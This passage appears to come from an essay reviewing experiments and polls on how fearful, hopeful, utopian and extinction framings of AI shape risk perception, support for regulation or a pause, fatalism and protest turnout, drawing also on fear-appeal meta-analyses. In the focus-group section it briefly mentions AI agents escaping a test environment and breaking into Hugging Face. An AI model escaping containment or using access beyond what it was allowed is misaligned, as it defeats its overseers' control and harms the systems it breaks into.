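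Earlier questions in a survey can also affect how people answer a policy question. In another study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans several questions about human extinction, including whether funding work to reduce its risk was more important than funding areas such as education and healthcare. The average answer was 5.43 on a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4, so respondents leaned towards funding work on extinction risk. Gallup's voters, choosing priorities for an election, put healthcare near the top. People who have just spent several minutes thinking about extinction will probably give it a higher priority than they would when deciding how to vote.

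### Fear, and hope of reducing the danger

The most direct evidence on fearful and hopeful messages about catastrophic AI comes from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article dealt only with the danger, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

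The hopeful article was about people's ability to reduce the risk, and none of the articles promised utopia, so the experiment does not compare utopia with extinction. In the model, the hopeful article mainly concerns r, the share of the danger that a policy would remove.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest rating was a third as large as in the control group. The groups differed in the same way when Roniger asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years.

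She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. She also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, after a short summary of the arguments on both sides. The fear article had the strongest effect on responses to that question.

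The hope article raised perceived risk less than the fear article did, but increased support for regulation just as much. The model may explain how. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in the control group put the chance of catastrophe (p) at 5% and think regulation would remove a fifth of the danger (r). They would then expect regulation to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The fear article raises p to 8% and leaves r unchanged, so the expected reduction is 1.6 points. The hope article raises p only to 6% but raises r to three-tenths, so the expected reduction is 1.8 points. Roniger's analysis is consistent with this explanation. Readers of the hope article thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible, and both beliefs went with more support for regulation.

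A pause differs from regulation because good news about safety work can make a pause seem unnecessary. Readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less, while those who felt more afraid tended to support both a pause and regulation more. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for a regulator might therefore choose different articles, even if they agree about the danger.

Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not readers' feelings or beliefs about regulation. People who already favoured regulation may have been readier to believe that it would work and to trust an article that said so. The evidence that efficacy and credibility explain the increase in support is therefore weaker than the evidence that all three articles raised it. Each emotion also had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger acknowledged that she tested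 too many things without firm hypotheses and advised caution in interpreting the results.

She did measure intentions to act. Readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article were both more likely than the control group to say that they would look for information about AI's risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The effects were small, and given the gap between promised and actual signatures on Change.org, these intentions are weak evidence that people will follow through.

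### Good news and support for regulation

Good news about AI itself might lower support for regulation, even if hope about reducing a danger can raise it. The environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues gives some evidence, although its subject is much narrower than utopia. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, and the negative text compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article.

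Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. Positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points and negative texts raised it by 5.4.

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, which overstates the evidence. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Only the version that cited a news article had a significant effect, a fall of 6.0 points. They also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they had preregistered their predictions, but two-sided tests would roughly double each p-value and make the result for the news version non-significant too. The results suggest only that positive messages may have slightly lowered support for regulation.

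The same positive texts had a much clearer effect on subsidies, raising support for public funding of AI-run heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points. This is probably because the texts were about energy use in buildings, and people seem to have applied the message mainly to the policy that matched it. If so, talk of AI curing cancer might raise support for research subsidies more than it lowers support for safety rules.

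People who read bad news about AI's electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, whereas good news about buildings had no significant effect on that judgment. Similarly, in the 2024 study that used mock news articles, the gloomy article changed views more than the hopeful one.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced speeches

Battiston and colleagues had three groups each read a different short speech by a fictitious politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer and worse jobs, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, combined the two forecasts and promised both kinds of policy. None mentioned extinction, and the best future they described was a growing economy, so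 the speeches cover some of the middle outcomes that the utopia-or-extinction framing omits.

The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Would sign one of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

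The balanced speech made people more likely to want government action and less likely to say they would sign anything. Whether balance appears to help or hurt a campaign therefore depends on which answer a study measures. Battiston and colleagues found that the fall in willingness to sign came mostly from people without settled views. Perhaps hearing that the future is uncertain gave them a reason to wait.

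As with Bingaman and colleagues' one-sentence messages, the averages can be used to check whether the effects of optimism and pessimism add up. If they do, the balanced speech should change demand for intervention by −2.6 + 6.7 = 4.1 points. The actual change was 4.0, with a standard error for the comparison of about 1.8 points. So combining good and bad economic news in one speech seems to have had no effect on demand for intervention beyond the sum of their separate effects. This may not hold for extinction and utopia, which are much more extreme.

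The researchers could not tell from people's desire for action which action they wanted. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, in which the politician promised only to promote AI, slightly raised support for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage. But support for taxing companies that use robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered the policy questions again, and the four groups no longer differed. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but not one of 2.6. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened in between, and either could have masked the effect of a speech that people had read once. Still, a single message seems to have changed policy preferences only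 briefly. A framing that people meet every week probably matters more than a headline they see once, but no experiment described here tested repeated exposure.

Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, and about 9% dropped out at that point. Younger, less educated and poorer people were more likely to leave, which could have skewed the results. The main results remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to correct for this.

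### Ranking messages by how persuasive they are

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 warnings, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

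Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to persuade, because the method forces people to choose and some theme must come last even if every message works. Suppose 3 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading nothing, 8 after reading about extinction and 12 after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it more than doubled the number of signatures. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have needed a control group and a real petition. People are also poor at predicting what they will do, as the Change.org figures show.

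The ranking also doesn't measure distortion, because it contains no probability, no fact to check and no comparison between people who saw different messages. A persuasive message could leave its readers with accurate beliefs or badly inflated ones. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they explain that, after a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot, people may overestimate how common such deaths are because an example comes easily to mind. They still recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to raise AI's salience. By the benchmark test, a story that makes a rare harm seem common distorts judgment, even if it mobilises people.

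Their purpose explains what they measured. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues openly that campaigners need to mobilise the public to obtain policies that reduce AI's risks, including extinction, which they take seriously. They think campaigners should begin with jobs and children, win rules such as safety testing and independent audits, and then extend those rules to catastrophic risks. They wanted to find the message that works, and had no reason to test whether it was also the most accurate.

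Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that talk of extinction puts people off because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies shapes responses to AI. In Roniger's experiment, the article that dwelt on catastrophe raised perceived risk and support for a pause, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people dismiss such messages. But she measured opinions, and Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly interested in action.

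### Has talk of extinction mobilised people?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, noting that internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the Center for AI Safety's statement. They acknowledge that searches are a poor substitute for counting activists. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a harder test of their claim because it brought warnings of extinction to a much larger audience.

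Only about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Organisers then called a national walkout for 20 October. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partner organisations, including Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. It also quoted a warning that AI could kill all humans, with a probability above 10%, the figure Hubinger had given. The partner list shows that established groups were willing to lend their names, but it doesn't show how many people walked out.

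The crowds were larger by late autumn. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that around 1,000 people attended a rally on 21 November held by PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI. Hundreds marched through London on 5 December. The marchers also opposed data centre expansion on environmental grounds, and one of the march's organisers, Extinction Rebellion, is named for the climate and wildlife crisis, not AI.

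The November 2025 claim needs some revision. Organised protest against AI has grown, and one of its main campaigns explicitly warned of extinction. But a rally of a thousand people is small, while nearly half of respondents in September's Politico poll backed a pause. Trippenbach and colleagues still look right that support is far ahead of action.

It's much harder to say why people joined the walkout. Several of its partners represent nurses, young voters or climate activists, who may have joined because of jobs, electricity or distrust of large companies. This fits the argument that campaigns should begin with everyday harms, but it would also fit a movement in which some people came because of extinction and others because of their jobs. An organiser could find out by randomly assigning supporters to receive an invitation about extinction, jobs or both, and counting how many from each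 group turned up. That would measure action directly, instead of asking people to predict it.

### What focus groups add

Weaker evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests why warnings may have become more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

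In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

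A real incident is better evidence than the opinion of someone who sells the product, so a shift in the second round may have been reasonable. It would be a distortion if people took a break-in by software agents as proof that extinction was likely, but we can't tell whether they did because Engagious didn't ask for probabilities. We also can't attribute the whole change to the incident, because the second script differed in other ways. For example, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The report gives no scores or number of participants, and its aim was to find a persuasive case for safety rules.

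In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The proposals included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. People can want such rules because they worry about privacy, jobs or children, so their support is not evidence that a warning about extinction has worked. They may also think the rules impose little burden, and in the model, a low C means that even a small p is enough to justify support.

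The description of a policy also mattered, as conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. These objections are about whether the rules would work, so a more frightening description of the danger would not address them.

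Engagious also tested an optimistic script that promised rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of these claims. Schubert and colleagues, by contrast, made utopia part of the scenario in their experiments, so participants only had to reason from it. Ordinary listeners can reject the promise, and if they do, it should hardly change how much they think would be lost through extinction or delayed by a pause. The utopian half of the framing may therefore influence policy preferences less in public debate than it did in those experiments.

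## Fatalism: expecting catastrophe and believing nothing can be done

People may ignore a warning about AI because they doubt the danger, or because they accept it but are fatalistic. A fatalist thinks nobody can change the outcome, whether they consider it good or bad, likely or unlikely.

### Five attitudes that look alike

Pessimism, anxiety, resignation and low personal efficacy are easy to mistake for fatalism. Five invented people show the differences.

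| Attitude | What it is | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Expecting a bad outcome | Amina puts the chance of extinction by AI at 60% and campaigns for a treaty every weekend |
| Fatalism | Believing that nothing people do can change the outcome | Tom puts the chance at 5% and thinks it would be 5% under any laws |
| Anxiety | Feeling distressed about the outcome | Priya puts the chance at 1% and thinks inspections would work, but lies awake over it |
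| Resignation | Having stopped trying | Marek thinks a treaty would work, but gave up campaigning after years of failure |
| Low personal efficacy | Believing that one's own actions make no difference | Helen thinks governments could remove most of the danger, but that her letters won't persuade them |

Tom, Marek and Helen might all refuse to sign a petition for a treaty, but only Tom thinks the treaty would be useless. An article explaining how a treaty could work might change his mind. Marek and Helen already believe a treaty could work, so Marek would need a reason to think that this campaign could succeed, and Helen would need evidence that governments listen to people like her.

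Rejecting one policy isn't fatalism either. Daniel, who also puts the chance of extinction at 60%, opposes a pause because he expects rival countries to keep developing AI. If he would support a treaty that bound those countries, he is pessimistic but still believes something can be done.

Some people are fatalistic about whether a technology will arrive but not about its consequences. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts, because it makes change seem inevitable when people have chosen it.

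### How to measure fatalism

Two probability questions would be enough to identify Tom. One asks for the chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing more about AI (p₀), and the other for the chance if they adopt the strictest rules that could work (p₁). The share of the danger that action would remove is r = 1 − p₁/p₀. Tom answers 5% to both, so his r is zero. Amina answers 75% and 30%, so hers is 0.6. Her overall estimate of 60% fits these answers if she thinks there is a two-in-three chance that governments will do nothing more and a one-in-three chance that they will adopt the strictest rules, because 2/3 × 75% + 1/3 × 30% = 60%.

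The Harvard survey asked only for the chance of catastrophe if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Also asking for the chance with strong intervention, before and after the event, would have shown whether the talk made its audience more fatalistic.

Question wording can distort this measure too. If the wording of both questions pulls answers a quarter of the way towards 50%, Amina will answer about 69% and 35%, and her r will fall from 0.6 to 0.49, making her look more fatalistic than she is. A researcher could check the result by asking directly whether strict rules would make catastrophe less likely, more likely or neither.

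Questionnaires that average several statements can mix fatalism with other attitudes. A researcher writing for the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan built a five-item "apocalyptic mindset" scale. Respondents rate whether America's future looks bright or dark and whether the country can solve its problems. On a similar scale for AI, someone who expects a dark future with solvable problems could get the same score as someone who expects a bright future that nobody can influence.

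The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, used a better design to measure collective efficacy, the belief that people can solve a problem together. Its questionnaire, printed in *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), has separate statements about whether the government, corporations and society as a whole can reduce bias in AI. Researchers can therefore distinguish distrust of companies from the belief that nobody can do anything. But some statements measure what people expect to happen, such as whether they are optimistic that the government "will pass laws". Someone who thinks the government could reduce bias but won't would disagree with that statement without being a fatalist.

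### What people who expect the end of the world want to do

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, found that people who think the world will end soon do see a point in trying to reduce global risks. If expecting catastrophe made people fatalistic, we would expect them to see little point in it. They surveyed 3,488 people, 2,079 in six pilot studies in Canada and the United States and 1,409 in a preregistered American study.

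The researchers used the pilot studies to build the End of World Beliefs Scale. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), it has 25 items, and the beliefs it measures proved distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. The items cover five dimensions:

- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or whether people will bring it about
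- divine cause, or whether God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

For the main study in mid-2025, the researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of the sample thought the world would end in their lifetime.

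Each participant then read about one randomly chosen type of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of American GDP, declaring martial law or overthrowing the government.

The table combines results from StudyFinds' report; Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*; and *Apocalypse now*, a summary from UC Irvine, the lead author's university.

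| Belief about the end of the world | What it went with |
|---|---|
| It is close | Rating global risks as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Rating global risks as more severe |
| A divine force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More support for extreme action, and more tolerance of risk |
| It will ultimately be good | More support for extreme action, and more tolerance of risk |

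People who thought the end was close were therefore more willing than others to support drastic measures. Earlier researchers had suggested that such people care less about the future, but Billet told UC Irvine that his results suggest the opposite. Belief in a divine cause is closer to fatalism, because it puts the outcome beyond human control. Even so, a believer might oppose extreme action because they think it is wrong to interfere with God's plan, not because they think it would fail.

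StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.4, which are substantial for a survey of attitudes, but most of the variation remains unexplained. StudyFinds contrasts them with political conservatism, which explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. The 6% is about who holds the beliefs and the 15% is about how people rate risks, so the comparison doesn't show that the beliefs matter more than politics.

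### What these results can't show about AI

The data are correlational. Petrova reports that the links remained when the researchers controlled for traits such as neuroticism and conservatism, but some other trait could still produce both the beliefs and the responses to risk. The responses to risk could also produce the beliefs, because someone already frightened of nuclear war has a reason to think the end is close.

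The scale also concerns the end of the world in general. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some people take this to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people read about technological risk, a category that covered disinformation as well as AI. The Canadian participants helped to test the scale, but according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the researchers did not test whether the beliefs predicted responses to risk in Canada.

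In a related experiment from *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy risk would affect their own lives. Distant risks came to feel closer, but whether support for policies changed depended on the subject. Making extinction by AI feel imminent might therefore not increase support for drastic action, even though people who already think the end is near support it more.

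### People who expect something good to follow

Religious believers often expect the end of the world to lead to something better. In the study, evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than other groups to see the end as good, and the nonreligious were least likely to. People who saw the end as good supported extreme action more than others did, though we might expect them to do nothing to stop it. Petrova writes that the researchers found this puzzling. When they checked, neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained it.

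Billet says in DW's article that people who think their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. This would explain why they accept more risk, but not why they also want drastic measures against it.

The measures may be part of the explanation. Someone who expects a corrupt order to fall before a better one replaces it might welcome martial law or the overthrow of the government as part of that change. If so, the question measured a desire for upheaval as well as a wish to prevent disaster. Comparing answers on overthrowing the government with answers on spending 10% of GDP would help test this, since public spending is a less obvious step towards a new order.

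Expecting something good to follow the end of the world may also make people readier to believe a prediction of it. The abstract of *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) describes five studies of people who believe in an immortal soul. In two, firm believers were less resistant than other people to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality made believers more resistant to scientific evidence for such an end. The studies concern whether people accept the prediction, not whether they think anyone can prevent it.

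The religious findings don't transfer well to the framing of AI as utopia or extinction. In many religious accounts, utopia comes after the end, so a believer can look forward to both. In the AI framing, utopia is what people get if they avoid extinction. The closest equivalent to a believer who welcomes the end would be someone who wants AI systems to replace humanity because they would be better than us, and few people in a general survey are likely to hold that view.

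### How either extreme could discourage action

Kendall-Taylor (2026), chief executive of the FrameWorks Institute, argues in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that the public thinks of AI as either utopian progress or unavoidable apocalypse, and that both views make people passive because they "suffer from the curse of inevitability". He asks why anyone would try to regulate a technology they believe is unstoppable. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology similarly wants to break "the trance of inevitability", and expects people who hear about the danger to respond with denial, despair or deflection.

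In the model of policy choice, utopian and extinction framings would have to discourage action in different ways. Utopian framing makes action seem unnecessary. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks action would remove a fifth of the danger. She expects action to lower the chance by 2 percentage points. If promises of utopia persuade her that the chance is only 1%, she expects action to lower it by just 0.2 points, so she has much less reason to act.

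If a warning raises her estimate to 50% and she still believes action would remove a fifth of the danger, she has more reason to act than before, because action would now lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The warning would give her less reason to act only if it convinced her that action would remove less than a twenty-fifth of the danger. An extinction message can make action seem useless, but only if it weakens her belief in action far more than it raises her fear.

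Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain can have little hope that action will prevent it. Suppose extinction is certain without action, governments have a chance q of acting, and action would remove a share r of the danger. The overall chance of extinction is then 1 − qr, so someone who puts it at 99% must think that qr is 1%. They may think that governments have a 2% chance of acting and that action would halve the danger, or that governments are certain to act but would remove only 1% of the danger. Only the second view comes close to fatalism.

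Critics sometimes treat a frightening prediction as a fatalistic one. Helena's *Charting a third way for AI* argues that many opponents of AI fall into "despondent fatalism", and cites Yudkowsky as someone who speaks of extinction as almost inevitable. But the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes extinction conditional on something people can still refuse to do. That claim is the opposite of fatalism, however pessimistic Yudkowsky and Soares are about what people will decide.

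Audiences may not remember the condition, though. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, raises the possibility that the public may shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming". The paper raises the concern that the short version would excite investors and speed up development. The short version also leaves out what people can do, so it could make listeners more fatalistic. Researchers could test whether people shorten the message this way by asking them to retell a warning from memory.

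There is little evidence for either half of the argument. The optimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested slightly reduced demand for political intervention, but it promised economic growth rather than utopia. The frightening article that Roniger tested slightly raised readers' intentions to act, so the result did not suggest that fear alone made them passive.

### Jobs, trust and political engagement

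The clearest experimental evidence that a gloomy message about AI can reduce engagement concerns unemployment. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, first analysed survey answers from 37,097 people in 38 European countries. Most thought that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for political and social differences.

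The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 400 Americans. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour and others that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports the same pattern in a second experiment in Britain.

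The American sample size gives a rough idea of how large the effects were. If 200 people read each message, a difference in their answers had to reach about 0.2 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2/200)) to be significant in an ordinary two-group comparison. Small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the real differences could be smaller.

The two scenarios in this research differed in what AI would do to jobs, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about describing AI's future as fixed or open to choice. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* quotes Granulo's suggestion that communicators tell people AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". This is a reasonable idea for a further experiment. The results show that people's views respond to a message about jobs, but a message about democratic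 choice might not reassure someone who has lost faith in democratic institutions.

The outcomes also do not measure fatalism directly. Someone who loses trust in parliament may conclude that nobody can control AI, or may put more faith in trade unions. People could also be less willing to engage because they are resigned to what will happen or because they doubt that they personally can make a difference. Asking participants what they thought would happen to jobs with and without new laws would have separated these possibilities.

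By contrast, Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech about jobs raised demand for political intervention. One likely reason is that the speech also promised to protect workers, so readers learned of a remedy along with the threat. Another is that Battiston and colleagues compared the speech with no message, while Granulo and colleagues compared bad news with good news. Some of the difference Granulo and colleagues found could therefore come from good news making people more trusting and engaged.

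### What researchers have not tested

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about AI utopia, AI extinction or both and then measured whether they thought anyone could change the outcome. Roniger came close by asking whether regulation would work, but that question covers only one policy, and someone who doubts that a regulator would be effective may still think a treaty could be.

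The FrameWorks Institute measured something closer to fatalism but used other messages. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants read either nothing or short texts about how AI works, its biases and who should control it. One group read a hopeful text that began "Together, we can create a better future", another read a criticism of the present situation, and others read both. The questionnaire included the statements on collective efficacy, so the institute could have tested whether hope, criticism or both made people feel more able to act. The charts it published to support its recommendations cover beliefs about bias and AI's independence from humans, but not collective efficacy.

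The FrameWorks Institute's toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking because doing so "reduces fatalism and fear", but the published figures don't establish that. In the closest result, messages stressing human involvement in AI lowered the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the group that read nothing. A person can learn that engineers design every part of an AI system and still think nobody will be able to stop those engineers.

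A direct test would separate the effect of the ending from the effect of believing it is inevitable. Researchers could write four texts of equal length: extinction that nothing can prevent, extinction that strong rules would prevent, abundance that will come whatever people do, and abundance that depends on strong rules. Each reader would estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without strong rules, say whether governments, companies and people like themselves could make a difference, and then receive a link to a real petition. With 400 readers per text, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of inevitability of 0.14 standard deviations in the ratings.

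If Kendall-Taylor is right, both inevitable endings should make readers feel less able to act than the endings that depend on rules. If extinction itself makes people give up, even the text about preventable extinction should make them feel more helpless than the text about abundance that depends on rules. A fifth group that read nothing would show whether the texts about rules made people less fatalistic or the texts about inevitability made them more so.

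## Evidence from warnings about climate change, nuclear war and health

Only a handful of experiments have tested warnings about AI catastrophe, and most measured opinions a few minutes after people read a single text. Psychologists have tested warnings about other dangers since the 1950s, including tooth decay, smoking and HIV. These studies have far more participants in total, many teams have repeated the same kind of test, and some researchers recorded what people did as well as what they said. If the findings carry over to AI, they are the best available evidence on whether a frightening message makes people act or give up.

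### Witte's account of acting and giving up

A fear appeal usually describes a danger and then recommends an action against it. The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to explain why some fear appeals fail. She introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes three steps:

1. **Threat appraisal.** The reader judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the danger seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message.
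2. **Efficacy appraisal.** If the danger seems serious, she asks whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on past experience and what she already believes.
3. **Response.** If efficacy seems greater than the threat, she acts to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. If the threat seems greater, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the message as manipulation.

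Witte calls the moment when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. People with moderate confidence in an action become more willing to take it as the warning gets more frightening, until they reach that point and give up. People who are sure the action works never reach it, and those who are sure the action won't work reach it immediately.

People can also fail to act without being frightened. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded. Witte's explanation is that they didn't see radon as a threat to themselves, so they never considered the remedy.

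Witte's model overlaps with the rough formula for policy choice, p × r × L > C. L corresponds to severity, p to the likelihood of harm, and r to response efficacy. In the formula, a greater danger always gives people more reason to act, as long as r is above zero, but in Witte's model it can also frighten them into doing nothing.

The model is hard to apply to politics. Witte lists angry protests among the ways people living near a nuclear reactor might control their fear instead of the danger. But a resident cannot make a reactor safe by herself, and protesting may be the most useful thing she can do. Someone at risk of skin cancer, by contrast, can put on sunscreen, so arguing with the warning is a way of avoiding action. A researcher using the model to study AI would have to decide in advance whether joining a march counts as action or avoidance.

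### Do frightening messages backfire?

The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015). *Appealing to Fear* pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total, and compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who received the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

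To find out whether too much fear backfires, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages were about as effective as the moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05. They suggest that fear helps up to a point, beyond which more of it neither helps nor harms.

That conclusion is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. Extreme fear could cancel the average benefit of 0.29 or nearly double it. Results also vary widely between samples. In one sample of 59 people, the most frightening message did worse by 2.58 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. Without that sample, the simple average of the 21 results changes from −0.06 to +0.06. The evidence doesn't show that extreme fear generally backfires, but it can't rule out a moderate backfire.

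Messages that told people the recommended action would work or that they could carry it out had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that told them neither. This supports Witte's emphasis on efficacy but contradicts the stronger claim that warnings work only when they include such reassurance. But the 0.21 does not show how people react when they believe nothing will help, because people may already know what would help without being told, as a smoker knows that stopping would.

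Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of reassurance. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The average effect of 0.31 is similar to that of the earlier meta-analysis, but it is not independent confirmation because the two share many studies.

| What the frightening message told people | Average effect |
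|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the action works | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 0.23 |
| They can carry it out | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether they can carry it out | 0.31 |
| It is hard to carry out | 0.09 (could be zero) |

Telling people that the recommended action works made a clear difference, but telling them that they could do it (self-efficacy) did not. Messages that cast doubt on the action still had a positive effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject a warning when they have no remedy. The self-efficacy result is weaker than it looks, because only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of information separately and measured intentions or behaviour. The other comparisons are between different studies, which may differ in many other ways.

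Roniger's experiment with articles about catastrophic AI fits this pattern. The hope article, which Witte would probably call a fear appeal with information about response efficacy, raised support for regulation about as much as the fear article did.

### How much of this is about behaviour?

About four-fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, and the average participant was 23 years old. Attitudes and intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis of eight studies in which fear appeals had a non-significant effect of only 0.11 on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured whether people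 got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake.

The effect of a warning also varies with its subject. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the average effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. Tannenbaum and colleagues give 0.24 for a similar category. Their figure may be higher partly because they included attitudes, which a message about the environment can change without changing what people plan to do.

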